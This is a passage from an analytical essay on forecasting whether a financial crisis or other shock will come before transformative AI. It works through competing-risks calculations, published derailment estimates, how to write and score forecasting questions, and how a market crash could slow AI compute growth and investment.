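The Metaculus and Forecasting Research Institute medians in the table predate METR's report, so updated forecasts may give earlier dates. There is also some reason to give the later dates less weight. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, AI experts had done better, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Eighteen months is a short test, though, and forecasters who underestimate technical progress could still be right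 that the economy will change slowly.

### The calculation with constant rates

Competing risks is the method for working out which of several possible events will happen first. In the simplest version, a shock has a constant yearly rate *s*, AI has a constant yearly rate *a*, and neither affects the other.

1. The chance that neither has happened by time *t* is e^(−*st*) × e^(−*at*), or e^(−(*s* + *a*)*t*).
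2. If neither has happened, the chance that the shock happens in the next tiny interval, d*t*, is *s* d*t*. The chance that the shock comes first and falls in that interval is therefore *s* e^(−(*s* + *a*)*t*) d*t*.
3. Adding this up over all future intervals, from *t* = 0 onwards, gives:

*P*(shock first) = *s* / (*s* + *a*)

Which event is likely to come first depends only on the ratio of the two rates. Doubling both would bring the first event sooner but wouldn't change which one it was likely to be.

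A forecaster who has a median date for AI can convert it to a yearly rate, *a*. If the median is *M* years away, then e^(−*aM*) = ½, so *a* = ln 2 / *M*. A median of October 2032 is about 5.9 years from late November 2026, which gives a rate of 0.693 / 5.9, or about 11.7% a year. With a crisis rate of 17% a year, the chance that the crisis comes first is 17 / (17 + 11.7), or about 59%.

The table repeats this calculation for other dates and rates. The crisis rate of 2.4% is the historical figure for normal times, and 17% is the historical figure for the red zone, in which both borrowing and asset prices have risen fast. The middle rate, 5%, is the working figure for the United States now.

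| AI median | AI's yearly rate | Crisis first at 2.4% | Crisis first at 5% | Crisis first at 17% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 63% | 4% | 7% | 21% |
| October 2032 | 11.7% | 17% | 30% | 59% |
| Mid-2042 | 4.4% | 35% | 53% | 79% |
| Mid-2050 | 2.9% | 45% | 63% | 85% |

The first row uses the middle of the AI Futures Project's 35% to 65% range for AI that can automate all white-collar work. The answer rises from 7% to 63% down the 5% column, so anyone confident about the order must also be fairly confident about when AI will arrive.

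AI and a crisis are equally likely to come first when their two rates are equal. At a crisis rate of 5%, this happens when the median date for AI is about 14 years away (ln 2 / 0.05), or around 2040. If the median is earlier than that, AI is more likely to come first; otherwise, the crisis is. The dividing date would be around the start of 2031 at a crisis rate of 17%, and around 2055 at 2.4%.

Including infrastructure failures raises the chance that some shock comes before transformative AI. Adding the working rate of 1.5% a year for a loss of essential supply brings the total shock rate to 6.5% a year. The chance that a shock comes first is then about 9% if the median forecast for transformative AI is the end of 2027, 36% if it is October 2032 and 69% if it is mid-2050. The dividing date, the median at which the odds are even, moves to about 2037.

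### Corrections to the AI dates

The 2050 date assumes that the panel agrees by 2100 that such AI exists. If the chance of agreement by 2100 is 80%, and half of that chance falls before mid-2050, the chance by mid-2050 is about 40%. This figure is approximate because it combines the medians of two separate answers. A 40% chance implies an AI rate of −ln(0.6) / 23.6, or about 2.2% a year, which raises the chance that a crisis comes first from 45% to about 53% at the normal-times crisis rate. At a crisis rate of 17% a year, the chance rises only from 85% to 89%.

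The AI Futures dates need correcting because they assume no deliberate slowdown. Suppose there is a one-in-three chance that companies or governments slow development enough to move the median from the end of 2027 to October 2032. With a crisis rate of 5%, the chance that a crisis comes first is 7% without the slowdown and 30% with it. The overall chance is then ⅔ × 7% + ⅓ × 30%, or about 15%, roughly twice the original figure.

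All of these dates are also proxies for transformative AI, since AI that can do white-collar work might take years to change the economy. If that took exactly five years from the first such system, a crisis at any time before the end of those five years would come first. Under the AI Futures date, the chance of a crisis coming first would then rise from 7% to about 28%. Someone could therefore accept the 2027 forecast and still consider a crisis before transformative AI a serious possibility.

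### What happens when the rates change

Because the extra risk in a red zone lasts only about three years, a better calculation uses 17% for three years and 2.4% after that.

If AI arrives exactly in October 2032, a crisis could come first at any time in the 5.9 years before then. The rates over that period add up to 3 × 0.17 + 2.9 × 0.024, or about 0.58, and the chance of at least one crisis is 1 − e^(−0.58), or about 44%. If AI arrives in mid-2050, the total is 3 × 0.17 + 20.6 × 0.024, or about 1.00, and the chance is about 63%. The constant-rate formula gave 59% and 85%.

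Almost all of the difference comes from ending the high-risk period after three years. If AI's date stays uncertain but the rates are the same constant ones as before, the results are 41% and 63%. A forecaster with limited time should therefore spend more of it on how long the present financial risks will last than on the exact spread of AI dates around a given median.

The AI rate may change too. If AI speeds up AI research, transformative AI is unlikely to arrive at first but becomes much more likely later. For example, a rate of 4% a year for three years and 20% a year after that gives the same median arrival date, October 2032, as a constant 11.7% a year.

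| Crisis rate | Constant AI rate | Rising AI rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4% throughout | 17% | 15% |
| 17% throughout | 59% | 62% |
| 17% for three years, then 2.4% | 41% | 44% |

A rising rate concentrates AI's arrival around its median date. This leaves fewer cases in which AI arrives almost immediately, before a crisis has had time to happen, and fewer in which it takes so long that even a rare crisis would come first. Losing the early arrivals has a larger effect when crises are common in the early years, so the chance that a crisis comes first rises in the two rows that start at 17%. Losing the late arrivals has a larger effect when crises are rare throughout, so the chance falls in the top row. Each change is only two or three percentage points.

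AI's arrival rate could also fall later, as it does after 2030 in Halstead's August forecast for the automated coder. A shock would then have much more time to occur before AI arrives.

### Why shared causes break the formula

The formula also assumes that the two events are independent, but both depend on whether customers pay for AI. Strong sales fund further research and help companies repay their debts.

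Suppose that strong and weak sales are equally likely:

| | Crisis rate | AI rate | Crisis first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong sales | 2% | 20% | 9% |
| Weak sales | 10% | 3% | 77% |
| Average | 6% | 11.5% | 43% |

The correct answer is the average of 9% and 77%, or 43%. Putting the two average rates into the formula gives 6 / (6 + 11.5), or 34%, which is wrong because the high crisis rate never occurs with the high AI rate.

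The link could also work the other way. Heavy borrowing might pay for faster research while making a crisis more likely, which would raise both rates together. Forecasters should therefore estimate the two rates within each scenario, use them to calculate the probability that each event comes first, and then average the results across scenarios. Shocks that AI causes need the same treatment, because their rate rises as AI becomes more capable.

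The formula still works when a crisis delays AI, because by then the crisis has already come first. It uses the rate at which AI would arrive while no shock has happened, so the input should be a forecast that assumes no shock. Using a forecast that already puts AI later to allow for possible crises would count those crises twice. The delay matters for the question of derailment, which is whether AI still arrives by a stated year.

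### A published estimate of derailment

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated the chance of derailment in their 2023 entry for an Open Philanthropy essay contest. They asked whether AI would be able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less by 2043, and required it to be in use on a large scale by then. They broke this into ten steps and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier steps had succeeded:

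| Step | Chance |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns new tasks faster than people do | 40% |
| Running AI costs less than $25 an hour for the work of one person | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Chip and electricity production grow enough | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail AI | 70% |
| Delays that AI itself causes do not derail it | 90% |
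| War does not derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail it | 95% |

The probabilities of all ten steps multiply to about 0.4%. There is about a 60% chance that none of the three external shocks (war, pandemic and depression) derails AI. Without these shocks the total would be about 0.7%, so they have only a modest effect. The first five steps multiply to about 1.1%, so the result depends mostly on technology and manufacturing.

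A depression can come before transformative AI without derailing it. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed one severe depression every 200 years, or about a 10% chance in 20 years. They gave such a depression a 50% chance of delaying AI beyond 2043, so the chance of derailment is 5%. Financial crises are much more common than severe depressions. Even at 2.4% a year, the chance of at least one in 20 years is about 38%, but most would not be severe depressions.

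Their figure for war includes the possibility that a country such as Russia would attack if it expected American AI to destroy its export markets and military power. They thought technology would make natural pandemics less likely but engineered ones more likely.

### Objections to the 2043 estimate

Multiplying many probabilities produces a low number even when each step looks likely. Ten steps at 80% each have a joint chance of 11%. The calculation is correct if every step is necessary and each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. But if AI could transform the economy without one of the steps, the result is too low.

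Allyn-Feuer and Sanders accept that their method almost guarantees a low answer, but say they chose steps general enough to cover different routes to the same result. They say the main exception is their claim that the AI will almost certainly run on ordinary semiconductor chips, which they defend at length. Their defense of the method is reasonable for chips and electricity. It is weaker for robots, because AI might transform the economy through office work and research alone, although their contest's definition required AI to do nearly all valuable tasks.

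Critics also doubt that the probabilities are properly conditional. Suppose two steps each have a 50% chance, but whatever causes the first to succeed always makes the second succeed too. The joint chance is 50%, but multiplying the two figures would wrongly give 25%. Similarly, a world that has already invented the algorithms and cheap robots probably has AI that can help design chips and build factories.

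Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that they allowed for this. They assumed that a world on course for transformative AI would build chip factories and power plants far faster than today and would already have much cheaper chips. They also assumed higher risks of war and regulation, so conditioning lowered some of their probabilities as well as raising others. Readers can check that these adjustments were made, but not whether they were large enough.

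The 30% in the war step also depends on when AI would otherwise have arrived. The pair acknowledge that a war does not make AI impossible, so the figure is the chance of a war that delays AI for long enough. A five-year delay would derail AI due in 2040 but not AI due in 2030. A single figure for derailment therefore has to average over all the possible arrival dates, and anyone who expects AI early should use a smaller one.

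The list also includes five ways AI could be derailed but no separate steps for events that could speed it up. A cheaper way to train AI, a government programme, or AI that automates AI research could bring its arrival forward. Critics who expect AI to automate research think such automation could shorten the wait more than everything else on the list lengthens it.

The pair considered acceleration within their steps, and they agreed that AI able to do research more cheaply than people could greatly speed up progress. But they doubted that it would quickly make hardware cheaper, because chips are approaching physical limits on energy efficiency. METR's findings at Anthropic make the pair's caution about software harder to defend, but the findings are much less relevant to the cost of chips or robots, which accounts for much of the low total.

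Their answer would also be higher for an easier milestone, such as AI that was as smart as people but expensive. The product of 0.4% is therefore not directly comparable with the AI Futures Project's forecast. Anyone who accepted 0.4% as the probability of transformative AI would expect almost any kind of shock to come first, because it implies that transformative AI has only about a 0.02% chance of arriving each year.

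### Writing questions about the order

Forecasters could estimate the order directly instead of working it out from separate forecasts. The simplest question has three possible answers:

> Which will happen first after 1 January 2027: (a) a financial crisis in the United States, (b) AI that can do nearly all white-collar work at or below the cost of employing people, or (c) neither by 31 December 2035?

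The question needs a written test for each event, a way to date each event, a named judge, and a rule for cases where both occur on the same day or the evidence is unclear. Under the threshold used here, the failures in a financial crisis can be spread over as much as twelve months, so the question could use the day failed or rescued lenders first held a fifth of all loans. The judge could confirm later that total lending had shrunk.

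The Forecasting Research Institute uses a majority vote of its panel to decide whether transformative AI has arrived. This avoids relying on a benchmark that companies can train their systems to pass, but the panel may vote months after the AI exists. If a crisis began during those months, which came first would depend on whether the forecasting question used the date of the vote or the date the panel judged the AI to have arrived. The question should use the arrival date and give the panel a deadline for deciding it.

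A three-way question gives the order but does not show how a forecaster thinks the events affect each other. Paired questions can show this. They ask for the chance of each event by the same date, and then for the chance of both. For example, one forecaster might give these answers for the end of 2030:

| | AI arrives | AI does not arrive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis | 4% | 16% | 20% |
| No crisis | 26% | 54% | 80% |
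| Total | 30% | 70% | 100% |

If the events were independent, the chance of both would be 20% × 30%, or 6%. This forecaster gives 4%, so they think a crisis and AI are less likely to occur together than independent events would be. The forecaster also needs to estimate which comes first in the 4% of cases where both happen. If the crisis comes first in three-quarters of them, its chance of coming first is 16% + 3%, or 19%. AI comes first in 27% of cases, and neither happens in 54%.

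### Conditional questions

A conditional question asks about one event on the assumption that another happens. To estimate how much a crisis might delay AI, a pair of questions could ask for the chance that the AI milestone arrives by the end of 2035:

- if a financial crisis begins before 2030;
- if no financial crisis begins before 2030.

A forecaster's conditional estimates have to agree with their other estimates. If the chance of a crisis is 20%, and the chance of the AI milestone is 40% with a crisis and 55% without one, the overall chance of the milestone must be 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 55%, or 52%. A forecaster who separately gave 65% would have to revise at least one of these estimates.

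The 15-point gap between 40% and 55% is not necessarily an effect of the crisis. If disappointing AI sales started the crisis, slower technical progress might have caused both the poor sales and the later arrival. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes this as a known flaw in conditional forecasting, which estimates only what tends to accompany an event, although people usually want to know what the event would cause.

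Better wording can reduce the problem. The question could specify a crisis that starts outside AI, perhaps in government debt, or compare cases in which AI had reached the same level just before the crisis. But each added condition makes the scenario less likely to occur, and forecasters may find it harder to imagine.

Researchers already use conditional questions about AI. In a pilot survey by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute (METR, 2025), 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters predicted how much AI progress would speed up in several hypothetical situations and what effects this would have. In the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, forecasters considered different rates of AI progress so that the institute could partly isolate the risk added by rapid progress.

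The next survey, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, used the same approach for economic growth, health and life satisfaction. Experts expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to cause 500,000 deaths in 2050 if AI progress was rapid, compared with 1.65 million if it was slow. In these surveys, experts forecast how the world would change given a certain level of AI progress. To learn about derailment, researchers would also need to ask them how a shock would affect AI progress. The scenarios should include one in which AI barely improves, since some shocks could cause that.

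Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional questions for policymakers too, such as how the expected date of AI would change with different levels of investment. A finance ministry could ask how much sooner lending would recover if the ministry had prepared a rescue plan.

### Scoring the forecasts

The Brier score is a common way to judge a forecast. It adds up the squared differences between the probability given to each outcome and the result, which is 1 for the outcome that happened and 0 for the others. Lower scores are better.

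Suppose one forecaster assigns a 19% probability to a crisis coming first, 27% to AI coming first and 54% to neither happening, while another assigns 50%, 20% and 30%. If a crisis comes first, the first forecaster's score is (0.19 − 1)² + 0.27² + 0.54², or 1.02, and the second's is 0.38. If neither happens, the scores are 0.32 and 0.78. Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe.

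For rare events, a logarithmic score may be better. It is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Someone who gave a banking crisis 10% would score 2.3 if it happened, and someone who gave it 1% would score 4.6. Their Brier scores would differ little, although one thought the crisis ten times as likely as the other did.

We will see only once whether a major shock or transformative AI comes first, and one outcome is not enough to judge whether 30% was a better forecast than 50%. Forecasters also need many related questions that can be answered sooner. Each year, they could predict whether a crisis will begin in each of 40 countries and whether AI will reach a series of smaller milestones. Their scores on those questions would give some reason to trust or doubt their forecast of which comes first.

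Three years without a crisis would be weak evidence for a lower crisis rate. The chance of such a run is 60% at a constant rate of 17% a year and 86% at 5%, so seeing one would favour the lower rate by a factor of only about 1.4.

Conditional forecasts are harder to score because they can be judged only if the condition happens. If the chance of a crisis is 5% a year, the chance of one within three years is about 14%, so about six in seven questions that assume a crisis would go unscored. Prediction markets have the same problem and must refund bets when the condition isn't met. It would help to ask about several countries, and to use milder conditions that happen more often, such as a 20% fall in AI companies' capital spending.

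AI could make it much cheaper to ask so many questions. According to Astral Codex Ten, AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. But about a year ago, the Forecasting Research Institute found that they did significantly worse on conditional ones, and experts there think they are still behind top superforecasters. The institute is working on a new test, with results due in a few months. Until then, human forecasters should check any AI estimate of how a crisis would affect AI's arrival.

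## How a shock would change the pace of AI

If AI shares halved tomorrow, a forecaster would have two reasons to reconsider when transformative AI will arrive. AI companies might have less money for chips and researchers, which would slow them down. Investors might also have noticed something about AI that the forecaster had missed. Some crashes give only one of these reasons, and sometimes the two shift the forecast in opposite directions.

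### When a crash is evidence about AI

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that AI progress is about to stall. If it stalls, AI shares have a 60% chance of crashing within a year; if it doesn't, they have a 30% chance. After a crash, the chance of a stall rises to:

(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.3) = 46%

But if higher interest rates caused the crash, and would have done so whether or not AI was stalling, the chance that AI is stalling stays at 30%. The forecaster should still expect AI to arrive somewhat later, but only because higher rates make data centres harder to finance.

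| Cause of the crash | Money for AI | Evidence about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interest rates rise | Less | Almost none |
| New models disappoint customers | Less | Progress may be slowing |
| A developer finds a much cheaper way to train models | Less for chipmakers and data-centre owners | Progress may be speeding up |

In January 2025, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in one day after the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a strong model that it said it had trained cheaply. Leicht counts this as an overreaction. Cheap training was bad news for chip sales, but it was no reason to expect AI to arrive later. Alphabet's shares fell about 13% in one session at the end of October 2026, partly because people were reading AI summaries instead of clicking on search results, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026). That fall is not evidence that AI is failing either.

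OpenAI's recent sales are more worrying. Its annualised revenue, a projection of current sales over a full year, was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), which carries a *Wall Street Journal* report, attributes this largely to the poor reception of GPT-6.2. Anthropic was meanwhile raising $81 billion in the largest public share offering ever, so OpenAI's sales may be flat because it is losing customers to a rival.

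Even a well-informed market may reveal little about transformative AI. *Finance and AI Timelines*, an online essay written when OpenAI was worth $260 billion and Anthropic $61.5 billion, argues that the two had similar chances of building transformative AI, and that the valuation gap made sense only as a bet on which company would sell more ordinary products. If so, a crash mainly shows that investors expect lower sales. Tests of new models are more direct evidence of technical progress, and a forecaster who already follows them should change the predicted date of transformative AI only slightly in response to market prices.

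### From share prices to research

A fall in a company's share price matters when the company wants to sell new shares, as Alphabet and Meta now do, though it doesn't reduce the cash the company already has. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*, reported on 31 October that OpenAI had lowered its target by $10 billion, to $20 billion. OpenAI's latest financing valued it at $1.25 trillion, so $20 billion would buy about 1.6% of the company. At half that valuation, existing owners would give up about 3.2%, which they could bear. The greater danger is that investors stop buying at any price the company will accept.

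Borrowing becomes more expensive too. By 25 November, the yield on bonds from CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, had reached almost 18%, according to Reuters' *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout*. The developer in the invented data-centre deal described earlier borrowed $9 billion at 6.5%, owed about $960 million a year and received $1.2 billion in rent. At 15%, it would owe about $1.54 billion a year, more than the rent, so nobody would start the project. The rent stops covering the loan once the interest rate passes about 10%. Loans backed by a hyperscaler's lease are still much cheaper than CoreWeave's unsecured bonds.

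Central banks often soften this effect by cutting interest rates after a crash. The Fed has less room to do so now because US inflation was 3.6% in September and two Fed officials wanted to raise rates in October, as The Ritz Herald's *Amazon, Alphabet and Intel Drop as AI Spending Spooks Markets* (2026) reports.

If companies respond to a shock by cutting capital spending, they buy fewer chips, but the total number installed keeps growing. The research institute Epoch AI found in October that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales had always grown at that rate, total capacity would also grow 2.5-fold a year. A year of flat sales would still increase capacity by 60%, and a year in which sales halved would increase it by 30%, ignoring chips that wear out. Only an extreme crash would shrink AI's computing power, but a much milder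 one could greatly slow its growth.

Companies then have to divide this capacity between training new models, running experiments and serving customers. *Finance and AI Timelines* predicts that nervous investors will push companies towards products that make money soon, such as customer-service agents, and away from building an AI researcher. One reply to the essay questions whether investors have this much power over OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, survived its board's attempt to remove him. If demand for AI fell, companies could shift idle capacity from serving customers to research, provided they could still pay for electricity and staff.

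### Capital spending since October 2026

By the end of November, none of the largest spenders had announced a cut in total capital spending. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft spent $207 billion between July and September, up from $113 billion a year earlier, and planned to spend $232 billion in the last quarter of the year. TechCentral.ie's *Wall Street jitters deepen on doubts over AI spending* reports that Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon signalled in late October that they would keep spending, even as technology shares fell.

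| Company | Earlier plan for 2026 | Latest plan for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | About $220 billion | Unchanged |
| Meta | At least $130 billion | At least $135 billion |
| CoreWeave | $35–39 billion | $37–39 billion |
| Nebius (rents out AI computing) | $20–25 billion | About $27 billion |

The Meta figures come from *Turmoil hits AI buildout as neoclouds face pressure*, a CNBC report reposted by Formosa Deportiva. The CoreWeave figures come from dpa-AFX's *CoreWeave Reports Wider Q3 Net Loss* (2026), and the Nebius plans come from CNA's *Nebius pares back 2026 revenue forecast on capacity delays, shares slump* (2026).

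Companies had probably signed most of their 2026 contracts before the sell-off began, so plans for 2027 are a better test of its effect. Nebius expects to spend $40–45 billion that year. SpaceX, which now develops AI as well as rockets, plans to spend $278 billion, about three times its 2026 figure, according to Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*, a Ukrainian summary of a *Financial Times* report. Hyperscalers usually give more detail about the coming year when they publish results in January and February.

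The strain shows in how companies raise money. CoreWeave's finance chief said the parent company would not take on more unsecured debt through 2027 at current yields, according to Gulf News' *CoreWeave Q3 revenue surges 168%, raises 2026 forecast* (2026). The company expects customers' advance payments and partners such as Nvidia to fund most of its 2027 spending. Some smaller developers have delayed or shelved public share offerings.

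Hindustan Times' *America's $10 trillion AI data centre boom faces delays* (2026) reports that delays, withdrawals or blocks hit 47 or more large data-centre projects during 2026. This count cannot be attributed to the sell-off, because it covers the whole year and local opposition was a major obstacle.

### How far existing commitments would carry AI

In a 2024 essay, Todd estimated that a 50% fall in AI shares might push back his forecast for transformative AI by a couple of years. He mentioned both lost investment and the evidence a crash might provide, but gave no calculation. In a later discussion of the essay, he argued that past investment had already "baked in" much of the growth in computing power. If companies cut their spending, AI might not slow for a couple of years, and by then new advances might have attracted more money.

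Leicht is more confident and expects the leading developers to keep going after a crash. He suggests companies may already have ordered all the computing power they need for general AI.

Both arguments are weaker now that AI companies rely more on debt. Todd acknowledged that when he wrote the essay, hyperscalers' capital spending was much lower relative to their revenue, so they could more easily have kept spending through a crash. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together spent about $45 billion more than their operations brought in, whereas a year earlier they had $36.4 billion left over.

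The reliability of a signed commitment also depends on the company's ability to pay. Meta has committed to more than $450 billion in non-cancellable lease payments, and its earnings make that commitment credible. OpenAI has committed to about $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade. Spread over four years, that is almost $190 billion a year, nearly four times its current revenue. OpenAI had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September, which would cover less than a year of payments at that rate.

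Some customers can leave if a data centre opens late. Announced projects can also lose their financing. In December 2025, the main financial backer of Oracle's largest data centres declined to fund a $10 billion site in Michigan, according to Semafor's *Oracle stock falls over US data center funding troubles* (2025).

The case for a year or two of continued growth is therefore strong for companies with large earnings and much weaker for those that must keep borrowing.

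### A calculation of the delay

Suppose transformative AI needs 100 times as much training compute (the computing power used to train one model) as today's largest models. This number is invented. Suppose also that training compute grows fivefold a year, close to the average of 4.8 times since 2020 given in Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*.

Without a crash, AI arrives after:

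ln 100 / ln 5 = 2.9 years

Now suppose growth continues at that rate for one more year because of existing orders, then falls to twofold a year. After the first year, compute has grown fivefold and needs to grow another 20 times:

1 + ln 20 / ln 2 = 5.3 years

The delay is about 2.5 years. It depends heavily on how much more compute AI needs:

| Compute needed | Without a crash | With a crash | Delay |
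|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's | 1.4 years | 2.0 years | 0.6 years |
| 100 times | 2.9 years | 5.3 years | 2.5 years |
| 1,000 times | 4.3 years | 8.6 years | 4.4 years |

(The delays come from unrounded figures.) If AI is close, existing orders cover most of the remaining distance and a crash hardly matters.

The delay also depends on how long the slump lasts. If growth in the 100-times case fell to twofold for only two years and then returned to fivefold, the delay would be about 1.1 years.

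Growth in training compute might slow even without a crash. About a third of the recent growth came from longer training runs, and Epoch AI considers runs much longer than a year unlikely. *Slowdown After 2028*, an online analysis of the largest training systems, estimates that their raw computing power is growing by a factor of only about 3.55 a year. Starting from that rate, transformative AI would arrive after 3.6 years without a crash and 5.8 years with one, a delay of 2.2 years. Forecasters who ignore any slowdown that would have happened anyway will attribute too much of the delay to the crash.

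Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives another reason to expect slower growth. Epoch AI roughly estimates that each tenfold increase in a company's total computing power adds a year to the time between planning a project and using it. Investors prefer to see returns before committing to the next stage, so longer projects mean slower growth. If the trend at the time of Epoch AI's analysis had continued, one company would have had $1 trillion of computing equipment by about 2030, but longer projects would delay this to about 2035. Companies could still keep training compute growing fivefold for another year or two by using more of their capacity for training.

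### Better algorithms

The calculation's largest omission is algorithmic progress, which lets developers train equally capable models with less compute. A crash might slow this progress too, depending on what researchers need most.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that they mainly need computing power for experiments. In their model, AI's capability depends on *A* × *C*, where *C* is training compute and *A* is the multiplier from better algorithms. If the computing power used for experiments grows at rate *g*, then after a while:

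growth rate of *A* = (λ/β) × *g*

Here λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If companies keep the same split between training and experiments, halving the growth rate of total computing power halves the growth rates of both *C* and *A*. The length of tasks AI can complete also grows half as fast.

Whitfill and colleagues tested part of this on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models within each family differ in size but use the same algorithms, and the length of task they could complete rose with training compute roughly as the theoretical model requires. Whitfill and colleagues do not consider the result decisive, because the test covered only two families and the gains appeared to level off for the largest models.

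OpenAI's own spending projections show growth slowing from about 2028, without a crash. With these projections as input, the model predicts that AI that can complete month-long tasks half the time will arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. For AI that completes them 80% of the time, the predicted delay is seven years, because more of the progress has to happen after growth slows.

Their estimate that better algorithms multiply the effect of training compute by about 3.5 each year can extend the earlier calculation. Suppose that compute and algorithms together would still bring AI in 2.9 years. At first, their combined effect grows 5 × 3.5 = 17.5 times a year. If compute growth falls to twofold after a year while algorithms improve as fast as before, the combined growth is sevenfold. The last 1.9 years of progress then take:

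1.86 × ln 17.5 / ln 7 = 2.7 years

The delay is only about 0.9 years. If algorithmic progress slows in proportion to compute, as Whitfill and colleagues' model implies, the delay is again 2.5 years.

The truth is probably between the two. Researchers can still have ideas and run small experiments when money is tight, but the value of some ideas only becomes clear in large training runs. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded in an older report that better hardware and algorithms were unlikely to fully make up for slower growth in computing power.

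AI that does research could shorten the delay. Whitfill and colleagues' model explicitly excludes the possibility that such AI could speed up progress without more computing power. METR found that Anthropic's own AI was probably responsible for most of the company's recent speed-up, which makes this exclusion harder to defend. But such AI still needs chips, so it would not make a company immune to a crash.

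### What earlier crashes did to technology

After the dot-com crash, American telecoms companies cut their capital spending by roughly half between 2000 and 2003. Lucent, which owned the research centre Bell Labs, cut more than half its staff. But home broadband kept spreading, from about 3% of American adults in 2000 to nearly half by 2007. Telecoms companies had laid far more fibre than they needed, so internet use could grow for years with little new construction.

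Revenue growth can slow much more abruptly than growth in use. Epoch AI's *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* gives the example of internet companies, whose worldwide revenue was doubling every year before growth suddenly slowed.

AI depends more on continued investment than the internet did. The fibre of 2000 could carry much more traffic, but today's chips may not be enough to train transformative AI. One participant in the discussion of Todd's essay compared AI companies with Apple, which held more than $250 billion in cash in 2017 because it had no good way to invest it in better phones. AI companies would easily find uses for that money. The dot-com crash is therefore a better guide to how people would use existing AI than to how quickly companies would build better AI.

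The fall in share prices in 2022 had little visible effect on AI. As interest rates rose, Nvidia's shares were down about 60% at one point that year. OpenAI still trained GPT-4 and released ChatGPT, and developers kept increasing training compute. At the time, a few rich companies could pay for the largest training runs without borrowing much.

AI winters were far more damaging. In 1966, a committee advising the American government reported that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and most public funding for it ended. In Britain, the mathematician James Lighthill reported in 1973 that AI research had failed to meet its goals. The government then withdrew support from most of the field, and large-scale funding did not return until 1983. Another winter began in 1987, when the market for Lisp machines (specialised computers for AI programs)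 collapsed because cheaper general-purpose computers could run the same software.

These winters each lasted most of a decade, and the loss of funding was only part of the cause. Funders withdrew because progress had disappointed them, so AI would probably have advanced slowly even with full funding. Research also continued. The work that popularised backpropagation (the standard way to train neural networks) appeared in 1986, and other important neural-network research followed during the winter. Researchers now need data centres that cost billions of dollars, far more than the salaries and modest computers needed then.

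A crash caused by interest rates should therefore delay AI by much less than a decade. If it slowed compute growth for several years, a delay of about one to two and a half years seems a reasonable estimate for AI that still needs about 100 times today's training compute. A long AI winter would be plausible only if AI itself also stopped improving.

### Who might keep paying

Stronger companies could buy assets cheaply from weaker ones. Global Crossing, which owned a worldwide fibre network, listed $22.4 billion of assets when it filed for bankruptcy in 2002. The next year, a Singaporean company agreed to pay $250 million for a 61.5% stake, and the cables kept working under their new owner.

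AI chips could change hands in the same way. Analysts at the research firm Gartner expect 80% of smaller AI cloud companies to close or be bought by 2030. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, five hyperscalers already owned over two-thirds of the world's AI computing power in April 2026. If they bought the rest, more of it might go to the largest training runs. But buying used chips only preserves existing capacity, and it leaves the buyers less money for new ones.

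There is no sign of cheap chips yet. CoreWeave said rents for its older chips had risen by 30% to 50% since the previous quarter. The company has a motive to reassure lenders, but if the figures are right, they suggest that the sell-off reflects doubts about financing more than weak demand.

Governments could also keep AI development going after a shock. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) predicts that struggling American companies would seek more military contracts, and that Chinese developers would cope better because some of their money comes from the state. Progress in 2026 contradicts the article's assumption that language models were reaching a plateau, but its points about funding do not depend on that assumption.

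Military contracts are tiny compared with the industry's costs. In 2025, the Pentagon gave Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Together, these contracts are worth at most about 0.1% of what the four largest hyperscalers plan to invest in 2026. To replace a large part of that investment, Congress would need to act on the scale of 2008, when it authorised $700 billion to rescue banks and other companies.

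Such a rescue would be politically difficult. In November 2025, an OpenAI executive suggested the government might guarantee some of the company's infrastructure commitments. A White House adviser rejected AI bailouts, and Altman said OpenAI did not want guarantees for its data centres (Semafor's *AI stocks fall on valuation concerns* (2025)).

Rivalry with China could change this. If American companies stopped building while China continued, officials could plausibly present a rescue as national defence. A rescue could preserve much of the spending, but the government might support only one or two developers or demand military products in return, which could change what companies build. Rivalry could also lead the United States to restrict chip exports further, which would slow Chinese developers and encourage them to make their own chips.

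### Shortages of chips and power

After a financial crisis, the chips, factories and power lines still exist, so construction can restart once lenders return. If a war stopped chip production in Taiwan, money could not quickly replace it. Epoch AI estimates how long new capacity takes:

| Project | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Large data centre | 1–3 years |
| Very large power plant | 2–3 years |
| Major upgrade of a chip factory | About 2 years |
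| New factory for advanced chips | 4–5 years |

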